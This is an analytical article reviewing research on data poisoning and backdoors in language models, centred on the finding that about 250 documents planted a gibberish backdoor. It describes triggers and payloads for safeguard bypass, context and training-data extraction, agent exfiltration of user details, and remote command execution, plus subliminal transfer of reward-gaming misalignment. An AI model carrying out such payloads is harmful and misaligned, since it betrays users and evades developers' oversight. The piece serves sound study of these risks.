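# Could small-scale data poisoning make AI models bypass safeguards or leak private data?

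## What data poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places text in an AI model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. Much of the research on it concerns backdoors in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise the model works normally, so its developer may never notice it.

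The amount of text makes this hard to police. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Software can filter that much text, but people can't read it all.

### The training stages and who supplies their text

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This gives it a broad command of language, facts and code, but it is still a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

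Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations containing the kind of answers the developer wants. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and shifts it toward the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Some models also learn at this stage to work as agents, which use tools to do things like run commands or send data.

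The stages of training use very different amounts of data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built small agents from scratch and pretrained them on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the agents on about 144,000 example conversations and answers, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 command-line tasks. One person could check the 200 tasks in a day or two.

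Anyone who publishes on the web can try to get text into pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website with any text. OpenAI lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and so does Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Both companies also run their own web crawlers. But a model will train on a published page only if a crawler selects it and it passes the developer's filters.

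Post-training data comes from fewer people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers, hired through data work platforms, who pick the better of several answers and test the model's safety. OpenAI has vendors and experienced professionals write data for it. Both companies also obtain private datasets from third parties and may train on the conversations of users whose settings permit it. Any of these people could in principle insert poisoned examples. That would be harder than publishing a web page because companies often check such data by hand, as Zhang and colleagues note. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions infiltrating outside contractors as a possible route, and adds that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning.

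Many companies outside the big laboratories also fine-tune models by downloading an open model and training it further on a small dataset of their own. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify attackers in this setting by what they can access: the training data, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), adapters (small add-ons to a model that people share online), or a fine-tuning service that trains on whatever its customers upload.

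Someone who uploads a whole model has the most freedom, because they control the entire training run. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning. An experiment with an uploaded model can show that a model is able to learn some harmful behaviour. But it is weak evidence about how little planted web text would teach the same behaviour, because an uploader can use as many bad examples as needed.

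### Trigger and payload

Suppose someone publishes a few hundred cooking pages, each with the words "Aunt Olga's blue kettle" just before a limerick about otters. A developer's crawler collects the pages, and the developer trains a model on them along with billions of others. The model then answers ordinary questions with ordinary recipes, but when a question mentions Aunt Olga's blue kettle, it replies with a limerick about otters. The phrase is called the trigger, and whatever the model does when the trigger appears, in this case producing the limerick, is called the payload.

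Standard evaluations can miss a backdoor. The developer could test the model on ten thousand recipes and find nothing odd, because none of the test questions would mention the kettle.

Nobody types that phrase by accident, so an attacker who wants the limerick has to get the phrase into the model's input. If the pages had linked the limerick to rhubarb instead, cooks would trigger it themselves. Hu and colleagues compare rare strings, which the attacker must plant where an agent will read them, with ordinary strings, such as a certain sort of file path, which already appear on the machines the attacker cares about. Li and colleagues describe triggers that consist of a topic, a long text template or a switch of language, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition. A common trigger also fires for people the attacker has no interest in, and any of them might report it.

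Some poisoning involves no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to prefer one brand of printer over another for every user who asked. Backdoors differ from prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads while doing a task. Prompt injection works even if the model's training data is clean. A backdoor's trigger may also reach the model through a web page, but the model learned the behaviour it sets off during training.

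### The harms in question

The mildest payload makes the model output gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor because the model is useless while the trigger is in its input. Anthropic gives the example of triggers on websites that would spoil a model's answers whenever it retrieved those pages, and a publisher might even do this to keep models from using its copyrighted articles. To activate the backdoor, the attacker only needs to control a page or document that the model will read. This harms the assistant's user, who can at least see at once that something has gone wrong.

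A safeguard bypass is more serious. Post-training teaches chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a bomb, and this payload switches the refusal off. The attacker is normally the user, who types the trigger next to the harmful request, so ordinary access to the model is enough. The victims are the people the user then acts against. How much a backdoor would add is debatable, because users already get around refusals with clever wording (jailbreaking), and in 2025 NIST still described leading models as vulnerable to many such methods. A backdoor would spare the attacker the search for wording that works.

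In context extraction, the model repeats private text from its current prompt or conversation, such as a company's hidden instructions for its chatbot or records the chatbot has looked up. The victims are the company and the people in the records. The attacker must be able to query the application that holds the text and see its reply. If the text is in another user's chat, the model repeats it only to that user, so the attacker needs another way to read the reply. Models that haven't been poisoned leak too. NIST cites work in which a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets, so a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it works better than such queries.

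An agent, unlike a chatbot, can send data to an outside server. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, study an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and offers it on a public platform as a specialist assistant. The attacker chooses trigger words that users in that field would type anyway. When one appears, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as name, location and contact details, and sends this to the attacker's server in what looks like a web search. The attacker doesn't need to intervene in the conversation. But the attack works only if the user installs that particular model, the agent has both a memory of the user and a tool that can contact outside servers, and the attacker runs a server to receive the data.

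Training-data extraction recovers text that a model memorised during training. This is possible to some extent without a backdoor, but *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a publisher of open models could use one to extract much more. Before release, the publisher trains the model to recite questions from its training data when given a special instruction. If a company then fine-tunes the model on its own private questions and answers, the instruction also works on the new data. The publisher needs only to query the company's finished product to collect it. This exposes data the company paid for, which may include details about its customers.

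The last harm is that the agent runs an attacker's command. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one fixed payload could do almost anything the agent's permissions allow. The victim is the computer's owner. The attack works only if the trigger reaches the agent, the server is up, the agent is allowed to run such a command, and no person or filter stops it.

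### How researchers measure success

Poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data, and poison rate is their share of all the data. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, into the training data of models of different sizes. That count was a rate of 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on far more text.

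It matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier experiments often assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. With 10 trillion tokens of training text, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, or roughly six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could place that much text, but many could write 250 documents. The number of documents isn't the only factor, though, because documents vary in length. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page bigger.

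The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and the payload the next time. Researchers therefore sample many answers per prompt and report the single-attempt rate, the best-of-32 success rate, or both. The single-attempt rate is the share of all answers that contain the payload. The best-of-32 success rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contains it.

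If a model answers ten prompts 32 times each and the payload appears in eight of the 320 answers, the single-attempt rate is 2.5%. The best-of-32 rate is 80% if those eight answers belong to eight different prompts, but 10% if they all belong to one.

Hu and colleagues found gaps of this kind. In the largest agent they trained, with 0.1% poison, the rare-string trigger succeeded in 1.8% of single attempts and 10.5% of best-of-32 tests. The rates for the ordinary-string trigger were 50.9% and 92.7%. If every answer had carried the same independent 1.8% chance, the best-of-32 rate would have been about 44%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs. Hu and colleagues defend best-of-32 by arguing that a working agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair for an attacker who can keep trying or has many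 targets, but the single-attempt rate is a better guide for one person who encounters the trigger once.

Some payloads call for a measure of degree rather than a yes-or-no count. For context extraction, Zhang, Rando and colleagues measure how much of the prompt the model repeats and take the highest score from ten answers. For gibberish, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a stretch of text is. Comparing a leakage score with a best-of-32 rate therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

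Researchers run two checks alongside any of these figures. They run the prompts without the trigger to check that the model behaves normally, and they test persistence, meaning whether the backdoor still works after further training on clean data. Persistence matters most for poison in pretraining data, because the model then goes through all of post-training before people use it.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes models of up to 13 billion parameters (learned weights) output gibberish. The result drew wide attention to data poisoning, but Anthropic said at the time that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. What can we infer from this result about the chance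 of planting a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, give away private data or run an attacker's commands?

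## The experiments that made models produce gibberish

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Earlier work couldn't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, gave models of every size the same amount of text, so the same share always meant the same number of poisoned documents.

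### The set-up

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model whose researchers found that it makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

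Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes with each of three poison counts, making 12 configurations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which added another 12. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, because chance affects how a training run turns out.

Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic says it chose gibberish as the payload because success is easy to define and can be measured in a model that has had no post-training. A safeguard bypass can't be measured at that stage, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse anything and will continue a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. To test for a bypass, the researchers would have had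 to post-train every model first, and they couldn't have tracked the backdoor as it formed during pretraining.

To measure success, they took 300 excerpts of clean text and had the model continue each one with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the text's perplexity is

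$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens score much higher than fluent text, where each word follows fairly predictably from the words before it. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful if perplexity is at least 50 higher with the trigger than without it. They chose that threshold by judging when the output had visibly degraded, but most of the results are so far from it that its exact value hardly matters.

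This measure compares two outputs of the same model, so it doesn't detect damage to the model as a whole. To study that damage, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compare poisoned and clean models on ordinary text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They use more poison than a backdoor needs and find that perplexity rises roughly as a power of the poison rate. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how much bad text it takes to make a model worse in general.

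### What 250 documents did

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. By the end of training, the attack with 250 documents had increased perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They made up about one token in 620,000 of the 13B model's training data (0.00016%) and about one in 29,000 of the 600M model's (0.0035%). If the attack had required the same share of the 13B model's data as of the 600M model's, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

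The table gives the results for 250 documents. The last two columns are approximate readings from a chart that Anthropic published.

| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate | Point in training when perplexity began to rise | Rise at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
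| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the most concentrated poison, yet it learned the backdoor last and most weakly. If clean data diluted the poison, we would expect the reverse. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly vanished. All four models began producing gibberish between about a quarter and a half of the way through training, and they ended with rises of 355 to 460.

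The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but it seems to have come close to working, at least in the larger models. In the 7B and 13B runs with more poisoned documents, perplexity started to climb once the model had trained on about 100 to 125 of them. The 600M model needed roughly 150 to 250. So the minimum number of poisoned documents varied by a factor of about two over this range, while the amount of training data grew 22-fold.

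In those comparisons the larger models also trained on more data. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the dilution from the extra data. The runs with half and double the data isolate the effect of dilution because they keep the model size fixed. The 600M model began to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2B model showed the same pattern. This suggests that clean text does little to dilute the poison. One plausible reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it never shows the model what should follow the trigger.

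In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically analyse a very small classifier whose training data falls into two classes. An attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to those examples and gives them the wrong label. As the share shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the classifier works with fixed features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can adapt its features to the data, as modern networks do.

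The poisoned share of the training data fell 22-fold between the 600M and 13B models. To offset that drop, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong under the first rule and 2.2 times as strong under the second. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and didn't need a stronger one. The theory makes their result less surprising but doesn't predict it. It also assumes unlimited data, so its equations don't include the number of poisoned examples, and it isn't clear what trigger strength would mean for a phrase in a document.

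### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an easy payload because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second one, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They describe gibberish as a collapse of the model's output distribution (the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens) and the language switch as a targeted shift. To switch, the model must make German words more probable, which is closer to what an attacker with a specific goal would want. The test checked only whether the language changed, not how good the German was.

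To avoid the cost of full pretraining, the researchers resumed training Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions, along with everything needed to continue training them. At each training step, the model reads a batch of texts and adjusts its weights once. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had read, almost regardless of how much clean text came in between.

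The one exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when a batch held many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, however many examples contribute to each. They expect this to matter little in a real attack, because poisoned pages would be too rare to share a batch.

They also gave the model entirely poisoned batches at three points: about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and just before the end. Four such batches produced a high success rate at all three points, so the extra clean text that the later versions had trained on didn't protect them. Four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences. Packing the poison into whole batches must explain some of the gap between that number and 250 documents. Nobody trained a model from scratch with scattered German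 documents, so we can't tell how much it explains, and the figure of 250 has been shown only for gibberish.

The backdoor had little effect on the model's other behavior. The poisoned model's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original's. At first it sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but brief training on clean data largely fixed this.

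### How far the count rule holds

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, both for the language switch and for a backdoor that bypasses safeguards. In the German version, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to the results in which the required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

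Later fine-tuning work supports the rule but gives different numbers. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs testing backdoors that make agents issue hidden tool calls, all on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. So the count mattered more than the share, as in the earlier study. But this attack needed at least ten times as many examples as it took to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The two experiments differ in model, training method and definition of success, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the payload.

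The amount of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German when the user had a particular name. With 1,500 poisoned examples, adding up to 400,000 clean ones made no clear difference. With 500, extra clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. One model needed some clean data to learn the behaviour. It produced no German after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but answered in German 92% of the time in a single run that mixed 2,500 poisoned examples with 97,500 clean ones. The count rule seems to work best when there is comfortably more poison than the minimum, and dilution can still defeat an attack that has barely enough.

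### What further clean training did

After the German backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

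In another run, the researchers inserted five poisoned batches just before the end of Pythia's normal training schedule, then finished training on clean text. The backdoor's success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Going from 10 to 100 clean steps would therefore reduce it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so the last traces take very long to remove.

These clean stretches were short. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps is about 3.6 billion tokens, only about 1% of its pretraining. The gibberish experiments had no long clean stretch by design, since the poisoned documents were spread over the whole run. A commercial model might well have one. Hu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly follow the main part of pretraining with a phase that favours high-quality data, and that nobody knows how this phase changes the effects of poisoning.

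Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues prepared 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and the model answers in English. After 250 training steps, Pythia's backdoor had almost disappeared, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

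This is weak evidence about real safety training, which covers a huge range of requests and isn't aimed at a known payload. Souly and colleagues also caution that they used only small models and supervised fine-tuning, and that other researchers have seen backdoors survive in larger models trained by reinforcement learning. But this was the study's only test of post-training, and the backdoor mostly did not survive it.

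### What the study left open

Several later papers nevertheless credit the study with showing that backdoors persist. Hu and colleagues cite it, together with Zhang and colleagues, as evidence that harmful behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training. This is odd because two of Hu's colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, also worked on the study. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) cites it for backdoors that last through alignment and fine-tuning, and Halder and colleagues include it in a similar list.

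Souly and colleagues say in their discussion that they did not assess whether their attacks persist through realistic post-training. In the appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training". They say in their ethics statement that, for this reason, they haven't demonstrated a complete attack from start to finish.

Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish output can survive post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%. That is about six times the rate in the 13B model poisoned with 250 documents, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Even together, the two results don't show that 250 documents can plant a lasting backdoor in a 13B model.

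The experiments also tested a narrow range of payloads. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short announcement of the results, mentions that backdoors can make models leak sensitive data, but the experiments did not show this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as making such attacks more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model to send data out. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

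The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Training sets ranged from 6 billion tokens, for the 600M models trained on half the usual data, to 260 billion, a 43-fold difference. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be about 38 times as large as the largest of these. Applying the count of 250 poisoned documents to a model trained on that much data assumes that a pattern found over a 43-fold range continues over a further 38-fold increase, in models that also differ in size, design and data.

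## The argument from gibberish to harmful behaviour, and the evidence it needs

The 250-document result worries people mainly because of what it might mean for worse payloads. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A few hundred planted documents can teach a model to produce a particular output whenever it sees a trigger.
2. The attacker decides what that output is.
3. So a few hundred planted documents could teach a model to produce a harmful output whenever it sees a trigger.

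The experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters support the opening premise, at least for gibberish. The claim that the attacker decides on the output is weaker. Attackers choose what their documents contain, but what a model learns from them also depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn and whether later training works against it. The conclusion follows only if teaching a model to produce harmful output takes about as many documents as teaching it to produce gibberish.

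### How gibberish differs from harmful payloads

Mathematical work on backdoors helps explain why a few poisoned examples can be enough when the output is simple. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives proofs for attacks that use a single poisoned example. In both that paper and Seddik and Seddik's work, the output is just a label that the attacker picks, and neither theory covers an answer several paragraphs long. Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten threes and eights. When they poisoned 1% of one class, a classifier that could adapt its features chose the wrong digit for 97% of images with the trigger, compared with 15% for one with fixed features.

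Gibberish is an unusually easy behaviour to implant through poisoning. A model needs no skill to produce it, since one with random weights produces little else. Souly and colleagues measured only how improbable the text was, so almost any random string counted as a success. Post-training doesn't directly train against it either, because none of the example answers respond to a prompt containing the trigger.

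A safeguard bypass has to meet a higher standard than gibberish, because the answer must be coherent and contain the information the attacker wanted. An answer that begins by agreeing and then rambles, or gets a crucial step wrong, is useless to the attacker. Safety training also works against the attack by showing the model harmful requests and teaching it to refuse them. Those requests lack the trigger but otherwise resemble what the attacker will type. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary safety training overwrote their safeguard-bypass backdoor, although their gibberish and prompt-copying backdoors survived.

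On the other hand, a capable model may already have learned dangerous information from the rest of its training data. If so, the backdoor only has to switch off a refusal, which might take few examples. Small models could then be a poor guide to large ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently.

To leak private data, a model must learn a general rule, because the attacker doesn't know the private text in advance and so can't put it in the planted documents. The documents have to teach the model to copy whatever is in its prompt, including text unlike anything they contain. Language models are good at copying, so this may be easier than it sounds. An agent that steals data must also learn to find the right information, put it into a request and send it to the attacker's address.

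Running a fixed command is easier in one respect, because the model can memorise the exact string. Hu and colleagues used such a payload and say that it limits what they can establish. They didn't test commands that adapt to the state of the computer. They also didn't test a coding agent that adds subtle vulnerabilities fitted to each program it edits, a case they consider particularly worrying.

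### Two cautious readings of the result

Anthropic did not draw the argument's conclusion when it announced the result. It noted that earlier work had found code backdoors and safeguard bypasses harder to plant than gibberish. It also argued that the result helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, the main obstacle for attackers had always been getting text they control into a training set, rather than the number of examples they needed. They must also design a backdoor that survives post-training and any defences aimed at it. Attackers have to choose their poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

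Although several of them work at Anthropic, Souly and colleagues instead emphasise their conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to insert poison while the number of poisoned documents required stays about the same.

The number of documents still matters even if access is the main obstacle. Suppose one planted page in a hundred reaches the training data. An attack that needs 250 documents would then take 25,000 pages, which one person with some software could publish. An attack that needs 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take about 600 million pages of the same length. So the result removes an obstacle for anyone with partial access, provided it holds for the payload they want.

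The other cautious reading is that of *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which stops short of treating the result as proof for data theft. Its author, Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, writes the conditions for such a theft as

$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R.$$

For the theft to work, the agent must have access to a secret ($S$), the trigger must appear and activate the backdoor ($T$), the agent must have the authority to act ($A$), a route to the outside must be open ($E$), and the attacker must be able to receive and decode what comes out ($R$). The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the theft fails if any condition is not met. Poisoned training data can at most create the model's response to the trigger. Most of the other conditions depend on the agent's setup.

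Matsuoka also proposes a rule for combining evidence: showing that each step of an attack is possible doesn't show that the whole attack is. One experiment used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, others used fine-tuning to plant data theft, and others found pretraining backdoors that survived post-training. None of them tested whether 250 web pages could make a finished assistant steal data. Their success rates don't carry over to such an attack either, since the experiments used different models, amounts of poison and training methods.

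### Complex triggers take more examples

The argument also assumes a simple trigger. A fixed phrase is convenient for an attacker, but a developer who discovers it can block it, so an attacker might prefer a condition that many different inputs satisfy, such as a writing style or a combination of words. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies how many poisoned examples are needed to implant such a trigger and whether a defender can identify the condition.

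The central proof is short. Suppose an attacker has a secret condition and prepares training examples in which the payload appears exactly when the input meets the condition. If the finished model also reacts correctly to new inputs, the training process must have learned the condition from the examples. A defender who has equally many examples, and knows which ones meet the condition, could run the same process and learn it too. If the attacker needs $m_a$ examples and the defender $m_d$, then

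$$m_d \le m_a.$$

It also follows that poisoning can't plant a condition that no efficient training process can learn from examples. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly.

Kaneko then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to output a fixed phrase whenever all of $k$ chosen strings appeared in the input, for $k$ from 1 to 10. Inputs with only some of the strings were meant to get a normal answer. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. This smallest size rose with $k$ for both attacker and defender, and their sizes never differed by more than one step in the series.

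Another experiment used lists of 16 numbers as inputs. A list counted as a trigger if the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. Half of the test lists met this condition, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models reached 53–62% after training on 100 triggered examples, 68–83% after 1,000 and 86–94° after 10,000. Even this simple rule took many poisoned examples to learn. The task is artificial, so the numbers don't transfer to web pages, but they show that it would be misleading to assume 250 poisoned documents are enough for any backdoor.

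In a harder condition, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights before combining them. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models handled 82–87% of the training lists correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the poisoned examples without learning the rule. A test of a harmful backdoor therefore has to use requests that don't appear in the poisoned data.

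These results weaken the argument less than they may seem to, because an attacker can choose an easy trigger. Kaneko used the same payload throughout, so the experiments don't measure how many more examples a difficult payload needs.

The proof's reassurance for defenders is also limited, because it assumes they have labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer who suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to search the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but needed about three times as many examples when it had three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

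### Clean examples can make a backdoor stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*'s experiments on answering in German, one model needed clean data to learn the behaviour, whereas most writers on poisoning assume that clean data either weakens a backdoor or makes no difference. The training examples were lists of numbers and contained no German. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the poisoned lists, and training on them passed on the habit, an effect called subliminal learning.

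The researchers trained a model on 5,000 such lists, each with a particular user name in the prompt. After this training, the model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which were written without the German instruction and had a different user name or none in the prompt. With these added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the original name, and never otherwise. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

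Their explanation is that each poisoned example offers two possible reasons for the German habit: the task of continuing a list, and the name. A model that trains only on poisoned examples attaches the habit to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing lists, so the habit never shows. Clean examples contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a small regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears when the name comes up in conversation is

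$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration. With these values, $L$ is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

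$L$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, which fits the pattern Souly and colleagues found. With the same constants, the limit for 250 poisoned examples would be only 0.14. That isn't a prediction for real models, because nobody fitted the constants to pretraining data.

The effect also appeared with a payload closer to real harm. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion used to grade its work, after a system prompt told it to care only about passing. The researchers asked the trained model unrelated questions and had another model judge whether its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or malicious. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under that system prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only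 20% were poisoned, or about 190 examples, 15.7% of answers were misaligned. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate was 4.5%. These are the highest rates reached during each run, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned examples. The rate fell to 9.7% when the researchers used general instructions instead of matching tasks, and to 6.0% when they used mathematical word problems, which was no higher than without clean data.

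This matters for safeguard bypasses because safety training provides the same kind of contrast, by pairing harmful requests that lack the trigger with refusals. Training a model on these examples together with poisoned ones might teach it to refuse except when the trigger is present. But when the poison comes from web pages, the safety training happens later. *Homeopathic Learning* doesn't test that order, and its language-model experiments fine-tuned two small models, nearly always through adapters. The paper therefore gives reason to doubt that clean data always protects a model, but it isn't evidence that clean data would strengthen a backdoor planted through the web.

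### What would count as evidence

Given these gaps, an experiment on a harmful payload has to do more than repeat the gibberish result with different documents. The table lists what to look for in such an experiment.

| | Supports the worry | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The model gives usable harmful help, leaks private text it has not seen before or runs a working command | Only simple outputs such as gibberish work |
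| Poison count | A few hundred documents are enough at several model sizes and with different amounts of clean data | The number needed rises steeply with the difficulty of the payload or in step with the training data |
| Persistence | The backdoor still works after realistic post-training, including safety training | Ordinary post-training removes even well-designed backdoors |
| Success rate | The payload often appears in a single attempt | The payload appears only after many attempts, or no more often than with a jailbreak or a simple query |
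| Other behaviour | The model passes its tests and almost never shows the payload without the trigger | The payload appears in ordinary use, or the model becomes noticeably worse |
| Entry | Planted pages get through a real crawler and the developer's filters | Crawlers miss nearly all of the pages, or filters remove them |
| Scale | The attack works on models and datasets close in size to those in commercial use | The effect fades as models and datasets grow |

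By Matsuoka's rule, a single experiment that met all of these conditions would provide the strongest support. Without one, evidence on the payload, the number of poisoned documents and persistence is most directly relevant to the step from gibberish to harm. A study with one model size and one poison rate can show that a harmful backdoor is possible, but not whether the number of documents needed stays fixed as the dataset grows.

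A separate test should check whether the model behaves normally without the trigger, because poisoning can make the payload appear even when the trigger is absent. *SilentCall* measured this in models that had learned the backdoor. Among those trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 showed the payload on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The rest would be easier to catch, since a tester could find the payload by chance without knowing the trigger.

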